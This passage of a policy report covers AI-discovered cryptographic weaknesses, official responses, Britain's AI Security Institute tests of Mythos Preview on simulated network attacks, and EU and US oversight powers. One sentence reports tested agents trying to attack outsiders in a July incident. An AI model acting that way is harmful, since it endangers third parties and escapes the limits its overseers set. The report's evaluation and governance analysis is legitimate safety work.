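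Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of independent cryptographers. The panel published its review on the same day as the results. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^O(log n) for a fixed number of structured components, each of size n.

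A simplified comparison shows why this interested mathematicians. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. In the second case, enlarging the lattice adds much less security than designers had assumed.

The simplification leaves out the constants, which determine whether anyone could run the attack. If the exponent were 16 times larger, the attack would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps at n = 256. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The standards also gain security by adding components while n stays at 256, so a discovery about larger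 values of n doesn't directly provide a way to break them.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel still expected the new attack to improve soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the current standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and urged NIST to standardise more alternatives based on different mathematics.

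Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, though they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the announcement nonetheless caused a backlash among security experts, who pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories and that RSA was unaffected.

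The critics were right that the result was not an emergency. But the panel's request for alternatives was sensible, because governments are about to spend years installing algorithms that rely on the same kind of structure. It would be much easier to have a substitute ready than to start looking for one after someone improves the attack.

### The official response

The agencies' warning two days later was about different findings, which concerned algorithms already in use. Many people confused the two at first, partly because the agencies did not say which research they meant. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to the lattice work. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that it did not.

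| Date | Who | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography |
| 2 December | NSA | Owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems should "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | They supported the government's effort |
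| 2 December | NCSC | British organisations with valuable data or critical systems should take urgent action, on its existing timetable |
| 3 December | British cybersecurity officials | An undisclosed discovery did affect cryptography in use, but posed "no immediate threat" |
| 3 December | NIST | It remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and organisations should speed up their move to them |
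| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models |

In their joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director judged that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. This judgment is consistent with the NSA's call for immediate action. An attack may be too expensive for most criminals today and still justify haste, because attackers can store data and wait for the cost to fall. The agencies also had to give advice that would still make sense if the attack improved while operators were upgrading.

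In a statement late on the afternoon of 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical and high-risk systems. NIST also planned to publish a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained that NIST had named no algorithms and had not linked to the statement from its home page. The confidence NIST expressed also seems to cover only the published lattice work.

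*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the British confirmation from The Register. The confirmation shows that an allied government accepted that the discovery was real, but it added no technical detail.

### What the companies withheld

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in their 5 December announcement that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. A software patch cannot remove such weaknesses, so the affected algorithms need replacing. The companies said they had reported the findings promptly and had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

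They did not publish the names of the algorithms, their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Outsiders therefore looked for clues. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, inferred that the attack mainly affected elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which secure many web connections. He based this on the NSA's instructions, which told operators to search for these curves but accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary measures. He also thought the attack would run on an ordinary computer, because a new quantum method would pose no significant threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA had mentioned no advance in those.

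The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA asked operators to find everything outside its two approved sets of algorithms, and both sets already excluded the 256-bit curves. The agency could have written the same list if the weakness lay elsewhere. Matishak and Martin stressed that the guidance contains no claim that any of the listed algorithms are broken.

Other hints also point to the 256-bit curves as the most likely candidate, but neither the agencies nor the two AI companies have confirmed it. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

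Schneier also warned that a "broken" curve may be less dangerous than the word suggests. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would probably call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹¹⁰, even though nobody has enough computing power to run it. An attack that took 2⁷⁰ steps would be a serious danger to banks and governments. Outsiders can't tell which kind of problem this is without at least a rough estimate of the number of steps.

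Publishing the method would help attackers before defenders could respond, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Naming only the algorithm would help attackers less, though it would still show a foreign laboratory what to target with its own models. But without the name, a hospital group that uses RSA in one system and P-256 in another has to guess from the NSA's list which to replace first.

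It also encouraged alarm, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the warning. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was a fair description of the public evidence on 3 December. The companies' statement two days later showed that they had found real mathematical weaknesses, but it did not show that anyone could use them.

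### What operators were told to do

R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarises the six steps in the NSA's guidance. Operators first list the cryptography in their systems, then remove weak options from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Next they set up new certificate authorities, the services that certify the identity of computers and software, so they can issue new certificates and sign their software again. They then update firmware, the basic software built into devices, and isolate or closely monitor whatever they can't fix.

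The NSA temporarily allowed RSA-3072 and P-384 for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures. It also accepted hybrid key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to defeat both. Valsorda took this as a sign of real urgency, because the NSA had previously discouraged hybrids.

Operators can change some TLS settings the same day, but completing the whole list takes months or years. They have to set up certificate authorities before they can issue new certificates, and some equipment can't take new firmware. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found the guidance sound but thought the word "immediate" was dangerous. Agencies should start right away, but trying to finish immediately might cause serious outages.

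### Why the agencies had an answer ready

The NSA is responsible for protecting National Security Systems against quantum attack. It published guidance on the threat in 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. In 2022, it told owners and vendors which quantum-resistant algorithms those systems would have to use and aimed to complete the change by 2035 (NSA, 2022). The NSA's rules require new equipment for National Security Systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The December guidance came 30 days before that deadline.

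Federal law makes NIST responsible for setting encryption standards for civilian agencies. In joint advice published in August 2023, NIST, the NSA and CISA had also urged organisations, especially those supporting critical infrastructure, to plan their migration.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which requires federal agencies to use post-quantum cryptography in their most valuable and important systems, for key agreement by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Agencies must complete the whole migration by 2035. The Office of Management and Budget issued a directive on how to carry out the order.

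None of this has a counterpart for frontier models.

| Question | Encryption | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the technical standard? | NIST for civilian agencies, the NSA for National Security Systems | No agency has a legal duty to do so |
| Who has to comply? | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Nobody; developers take part in testing voluntarily |
| By when? | 2027, 2030, 2031 and 2035 | No deadline for developers |
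| Does a company have to report a dangerous discovery? | No | No |

These assignments made the December warning useful. The NSA could tell operators what to install on the same day it announced the problem, because the choice of algorithms was already settled. In the spring, by contrast, senior technology officials were still waiting for guidance on Mythos two months after its announcement. The NSA director can designate models with dangerous cyber skills under Order 14409, but a water utility can't learn from a designation how to defend itself.

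### Limits of the comparison

The last row of the table shows the main gap in the encryption arrangements. The NSA employs many mathematicians and NIST runs the standards, but officials said AI companies had discovered the weaknesses and disclosed them to the government. The agencies' duties over encryption did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to do so.

The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own codebreaking, though no public evidence shows that it knew. Dean Ball had raised this kind of conflict of interest over Mythos. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He argues that if the NSA knew and said nothing, it deprived everyone of the chance of a slower and cheaper migration.

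Outsiders also cannot use the December warnings to measure how quickly the government acted, because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret. A source in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October. If the findings caused that pause, officials knew about them for at least a month before they warned operators. They may have needed the time to check the results and prepare the guidance.

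The agencies also had an easier job than they would with most AI capabilities. A weak encryption algorithm has a replacement that everybody can install, and NIST had spent years choosing it because of quantum computers. When a model finds thousands of separate software flaws, defenders have to repair each one, even if a statute names an agency to handle them.

Progress had been uneven despite clear duties and deadlines. The R Street Institute observed that any agency starting its inventory in December 2026 had already ignored the president's June order and the budget office's directive. Only 16 post-quantum products had the federal security certification that agencies need when they buy encryption, so agencies trying to move quickly had few options. The deadlines for civilian agencies come from an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

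The two sets of findings show how much outside review depends on access. CIRG's members had the lattice papers for two weeks and could explain in public what the attack did, what resources it would need and where it might improve. For the undisclosed findings, the public has to rely on statements from the companies and two governments. According to Soghoian, the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy and could lose access if they speak.

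### The reported pause on research

The government may now be trying to control the research itself. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and let the agency see any significant finding first. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

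Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. The NSA's responsibility for the government's secret networks doesn't obviously extend to mathematics at a private company. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography, and in the 1990s the government tried and failed to restrict many strong encryption programs.

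OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies handle such sensitive work and "who sees what when". Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

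The proposed first look would give the government early notice, which no law now guarantees, and would not have to delay defensive work if the NSA had to respond by a deadline. The proposed clearance requirement would do more damage because it could exclude many of the foreign cryptographers best able to check the results. One source said some of them might even lose access to their own work.

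## Britain and the European Union

British officials were vouching for American companies' work when they confirmed in December 2026 that an undisclosed discovery affected encryption in use. Britain and the European Union often have to assess American work because American companies build most of the world's frontier models. Britain's testing body is highly capable but cannot make a developer cooperate. EU law can compel cooperation, but the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September for access to Mythos, which British testers had reported on by mid-April.

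### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (*Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI says it tests leading models before release, briefs British and allied officials, and has more than £15 million for research grants.

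According to the annual report of DSIT (2026), then the science and technology department, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers, and employs over 100 technical staff.

Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that AISI had almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim is about right, since AISI has put its budget at £66 million a year (about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound), which is 5.9 times the US centre's $15 million. Excluding the US centre's federal loan, the ratio is nearly nine. The staffing claim is harder to check because the British figure covers only technical employees and there is no matching US count, but it would fit a US centre of a few dozen people.

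The funding gap has probably widened since then. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so it may be spread over several years.

Transformer's third claim is that developers credit AISI with finding flaws in their models but credit the American centre with none. This is reasonable evidence that AISI does useful work, but a poor basis for comparing the two, because developers choose which findings to list in their system cards.

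The institute recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had worked at OpenAI and was the prime minister's adviser on AI. In Washington, by contrast, the White House pushed out the testing centre's new director after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Hiring from developers risks favouritism, but few other people know how to test these models.

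Leung's two jobs gave the testers direct access to the prime minister. She gave up both at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute also has close ties to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

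No statute protects AISI or its American counterpart. On 20 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed AISI. Four days later he put Lord Vallance, a former science minister, in charge of the AI Taskforce, which took over the institute and reports to the prime minister (Verdantix, *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*, 2026). A senior civil servant, Ollie Ilott, runs the Taskforce from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

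Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, feared the upheaval would take a year, which he called "an eternity in AI". The institute seems to have coped. Eleven days after the Taskforce began, it published its account of the July incident, in which agents it was testing tried to attack outsiders.

Britain has already moved its testers close to the head of government, which is what critics in Washington fear. AISI has continued to publish, but a later prime minister could tell it to stop, and no law would prevent that.

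### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI published its results within a week of the announcement on 7 April, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed them on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026).

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any that AISI rates expert-level, but Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. The testers ran each model five times and let it process up to 50 million tokens per run.

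Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also used two simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which starts with exploring the network and ends with controlling all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The Chinese model Kimi K3 later succeeded once in ten attempts.

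Mythos Preview never finished the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. AISI warned against treating this as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached that equipment.

The warning proved sensible. On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A utility that had taken the April result as a sign of safety would have been relying on outdated evidence within about a month.

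The improvement on The Last Ones is weaker evidence than the one on Cooling Tower. A model with a true success rate of 45% has about a 27% chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten attempts, and about a 26% chance of succeeding six or more times, so chance alone could explain a rise from three to six. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

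The results also depend on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI stopped each attempt on the networks at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Willison passed on Drew Breunig's argument that if spending more on tokens keeps turning up ways in, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. That is a useful warning about cost, but AISI's networks were undefended, and in a real company an attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to get caught.

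AISI's evaluation only partly supports Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws, although Willison thought it backed them up. AISI measured how well the model attacked systems built for practice, and its report left the search for flaws in real software to future work. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that the model can exploit flaws than that it can find them. Other tests also found the larger advance in exploitation.

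Even so, it was the most useful official document on Mythos that spring. The American centre was testing the model by 21 April, but it published Mythos scores only in July, as comparisons in a report on GLM-5.2. The British results were public, so CISA's staff and water companies could read them two months before CISA got the model in June.

### How officials used the results

The evaluation ended by advising organisations to install security updates, restrict access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protection against common attacks. The advice was not new, but it followed from the tests, which showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly defended network. Most organisations therefore had the most to gain from basic security.

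Ministers cited the institute's work as evidence that the government was prepared. One told MPs that the institute works with companies before they deploy their models and had done so with Mythos, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

They also relied on figures about the speed of progress. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, though nobody could tell whether that was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

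The technology secretary, Kendall, said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that AI models' capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. If she was drawing on AISI's cyber estimates, she stretched them to cover AI in general.

The effect on banks and their regulators is harder to trace. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulation, wrote to the NCSC about frontier models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The letter shows concern in Parliament eleven weeks after the announcement, but not that any bank had changed its defences. The US Treasury, which had no published evaluation to work from, warned the heads of large banks on the first day.

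Good testing did not keep the government's own systems safe either. In late November attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though the investigation was not finished. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

The October package included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for AI-based defences. The government announced the package six months after the Mythos evaluation, so little of it could have been in place by the time of the attack.

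The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, had not become law a year later. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require those services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment committing ministers to review whether government services should come under the same rules. The reporting duty would fall on the organisations under attack, so it would not require an AI developer to report a dangerous model.

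### Voluntary access and the delayed AI bill

AISI's agreements with developers are useful as long as the developers want to keep them. They seem not to have secured access to Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an unnamed insider who said AISI had not received the model, and reports that Anthropic declined to comment. AISI had tested the original Mythos before almost anyone else outside the United States, so a good relationship with a company does not guarantee access to its next model.

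The US government can also interrupt that access. Under the June export order, AISI's British staff would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5. The institute was testing the model again by 25 July. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the order, but finds that AI was not a priority for Burnham as he prepared to take office.

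The Labour government promised in 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. There was still no bill by December 2025, which an MP called "profoundly disappointing" in a Commons debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The MP wanted a comprehensive AI law and a stronger statutory remit for AISI. Members of the House of Lords made a similar case in June 2026, and one asked for AI principles "on a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

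Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the government gave its reason for not legislating. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was answering a parliamentary question about compulsory independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said Britain wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He said AISI's role is to build up evidence to inform the government's decisions.

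That approach works well for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because a regulator already supervises the bank, but not for a model like Mythos, whose most dangerous users would be criminals and foreign spies. No regulator supervises them, so a government that wants to reduce the risk has to deal with the developer or strengthen the targets' defenses.

Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims. People should be able to control AI systems and tell when they are going wrong. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine, and kept from bad actors.

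AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. At his request, AISI published a briefing letter by its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors warned him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on more powerful systems.

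The Compact is a good list of aims, but it has no agreed text and no way to enforce one. Its third aim would require a legal power to check developers, which no British body has. Business Quarter reported in December 2026, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British bill. The order matters because a G20 agreement needs the consent of the United States and China, while Parliament could act on its own to give AISI a legal remit.

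### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market, wherever the company is based.

Every provider has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Stricter rules apply to the most capable models, which the act classes as having "systemic risk", and open-source models are not exempt from these rules. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would have fallen below even this lower threshold,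 but the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities.

The provider of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

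These rules leave testing to the developer. The Commission's AI Office can intervene to judge compliance if the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

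No American or British body has powers over frontier models comparable to those of the EU's AI Office. But the AI Act allows the office to test models without requiring it to test each new one. The act therefore falls short of a standing evaluation mandate, and a developer could obey every rule and still release a model that no official had examined.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the act's duties already applied to models on the European market, but nobody could enforce them because the Commission's powers to demand information, carry out evaluations and impose fines did not begin until 2 August. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also points out that the act requires companies to reduce risks without specifying how far, by what means or how to measure success. The Commission's code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, asks for a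 detailed safety report on each model before release, but it is voluntary and lets companies propose the level of risk they consider acceptable.

The act's duties may not cover Mythos, although Just Security assumes they do. The duties apply to a model that a company places on the EU market, which means supplying it for use there in the course of business, even for free. Fable 5 clearly qualified when anyone could use it. Mythos Preview went to a limited group of mostly American organisations, and it is not public whether their European offices used it. The Commission could argue that even one European user makes a model available in Europe, and Anthropic could reply that a restricted research programme does not place a model on the market.

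The EU AI Act very probably does not cover a model that a developer keeps to itself or offers only outside Europe. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell widely will also tend to withhold it from Europeans, so the AI Office has the weakest claim to examine such models. Attackers who steal one could still use it against European hospitals.

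### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos

The AI Office's powers are for checking on developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did. The AI Act does not entitle it to do so, so European officials had to ask Anthropic for access.

Anthropic turned down an early invitation to discuss Mythos with ENISA and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came "at short notice". A week later OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who works for the company (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

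Commission officials then arranged to visit San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, making ENISA the first EU agency offered access (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). OpenAI's offer may have helped, because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to look less cooperative than its main rival.

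Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not use it yet (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the talks also covered how much Anthropic could see of European systems when EU bodies used the model. Both sides had reason to be careful. Just Security mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, and a scan of a government network produces a list of weak points that an agency would not want a foreign company to keep.

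The American export order of 12 June took Mythos 5 offline. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after the first partners received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

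The confirmation came 156 days after the original Mythos announcement. Anthropic made its offer about 54 days into that period. The export order was in force for 18 of the remaining 102 days, though its effects lasted longer because Anthropic still had to negotiate foreign partners' access with the US government. The order therefore lengthened the delay but did not cause most of it.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and, like AISI, did not get version 5.1. To avoid another slow negotiation, the Commission is drawing up a standard plan for access to advanced models. The Commission and its research service are also building a secure testing platform, which Techzine reported should be ready by the end of 2026.

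### Comparison with the United States

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known access to a Mythos model | AISI, before its mid-April report | ENISA, confirmed 10 September | NSA and the testing centre, by 21 April; CISA, around 10 June |
| Published test of Mythos | Within a week of the announcement | ENISA was still testing in September | Scores in a July report on another model |
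| Power to demand access for testing | None | Since 2 August 2026, for models on the EU market | None under Order 14409 |
| Power to restrict a model | None specific to AI models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall within the EU | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds |

Britain's AISI had the model about five months before the EU's ENISA, although both are foreign to Anthropic. The gap comes mostly from differences between the two institutions. AISI had been testing models since 2023, had an agreement with the company and knew how to handle an unreleased model safely. ENISA had to work out those terms from the beginning. It also asked for more than AISI did, since using a model to inspect government networks raises questions that testing it on a simulated network does not.

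Institutional differences also partly explain why Britain is more open than the United States. The two countries' testing centres have similar legal positions and both rely on voluntary agreements, but Britain has given its centre more money and let it publish. No British minister was in a legal fight with Anthropic that spring, either. However, it is probably easier to be open about another country's companies. When AISI reports a weakness in Claude, it does not embarrass a British national champion, while American officials have to consider what foreign rivals could learn about American industry from a published result.

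The export order had such a large effect abroad because the developers are American. The US government could cut off British hospitals and EU officials from the models in one evening, and neither Britain nor the EU had any legal means to keep the models running. American control may also explain why neither AISI nor ENISA got Mythos 5.1, although nobody has said whether Anthropic or the US government made that decision.

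The EU has some influence over these companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Its strongest legal power is to remove a model from that market, which helps if the model is dangerous but not if European defenders need it. The planned testing platform could shorten the next negotiation with a developer by settling the security arrangements in advance, but it would not help if the Commerce Department required a licence again.

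## Bills and proposals for a permanent federal mandate

No American agency has the powers over frontier models that the EU's AI Office has. In the summer of 2026 members of Congress proposed several bills that would change this to very different degrees. The one that got furthest in committee would write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law but let companies refuse its tests. Another would let the commerce secretary halt work on a dangerous model for months. None had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

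### The AI Security and Innovation Act

In late June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send H.R. 9363, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, to the full House. Members worked from a revised text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). They also adopted several changes by voice vote, according to the committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

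The revised text would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. Its director would have to:

- evaluate AI systems that matter to national or economic security, including those from China and other foreign adversaries
- offer companies voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests
- work on protections against jailbreaks, tampering and the copying of models
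- support voluntary standards for testing and security
- compare American progress with that of adversaries.

The bill would therefore create a duty to test models but no power to obtain them. A company could refuse to sign an agreement or withdraw from one, and the bill explicitly denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority. The duty would still be useful for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, which the centre can test without an agreement, but the bill sets no deadline for evaluations.

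The centre also could not publish anything a company gave it without the company's consent, and the material would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. No government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. That promise might persuade nervous developers to cooperate, but it might also prevent Commerce from relying on a company's own data to restrict a model, even if the data showed that the model could shut down a power grid.

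Two provisions would give the centre more influence in Washington. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could still force someone out after four days, as it did with Collin Burns.

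The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, more than the centre has now but less than the $27 million the president requested. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted a higher figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary.

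The centre's legal basis would expire after five years. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the legal basis would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last of the six budget years.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary "may" also study whether to move the centre to another part of the department or make it a separate agency, and what extra authority and money it needs. Congress would receive any such study within 30 days of its completion, but the secretary would not have to conduct one. The study would not have to consider a move to the White House, where the administration planned to send three of the centre's officials in October.

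In early August Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a more ambitious discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would give the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

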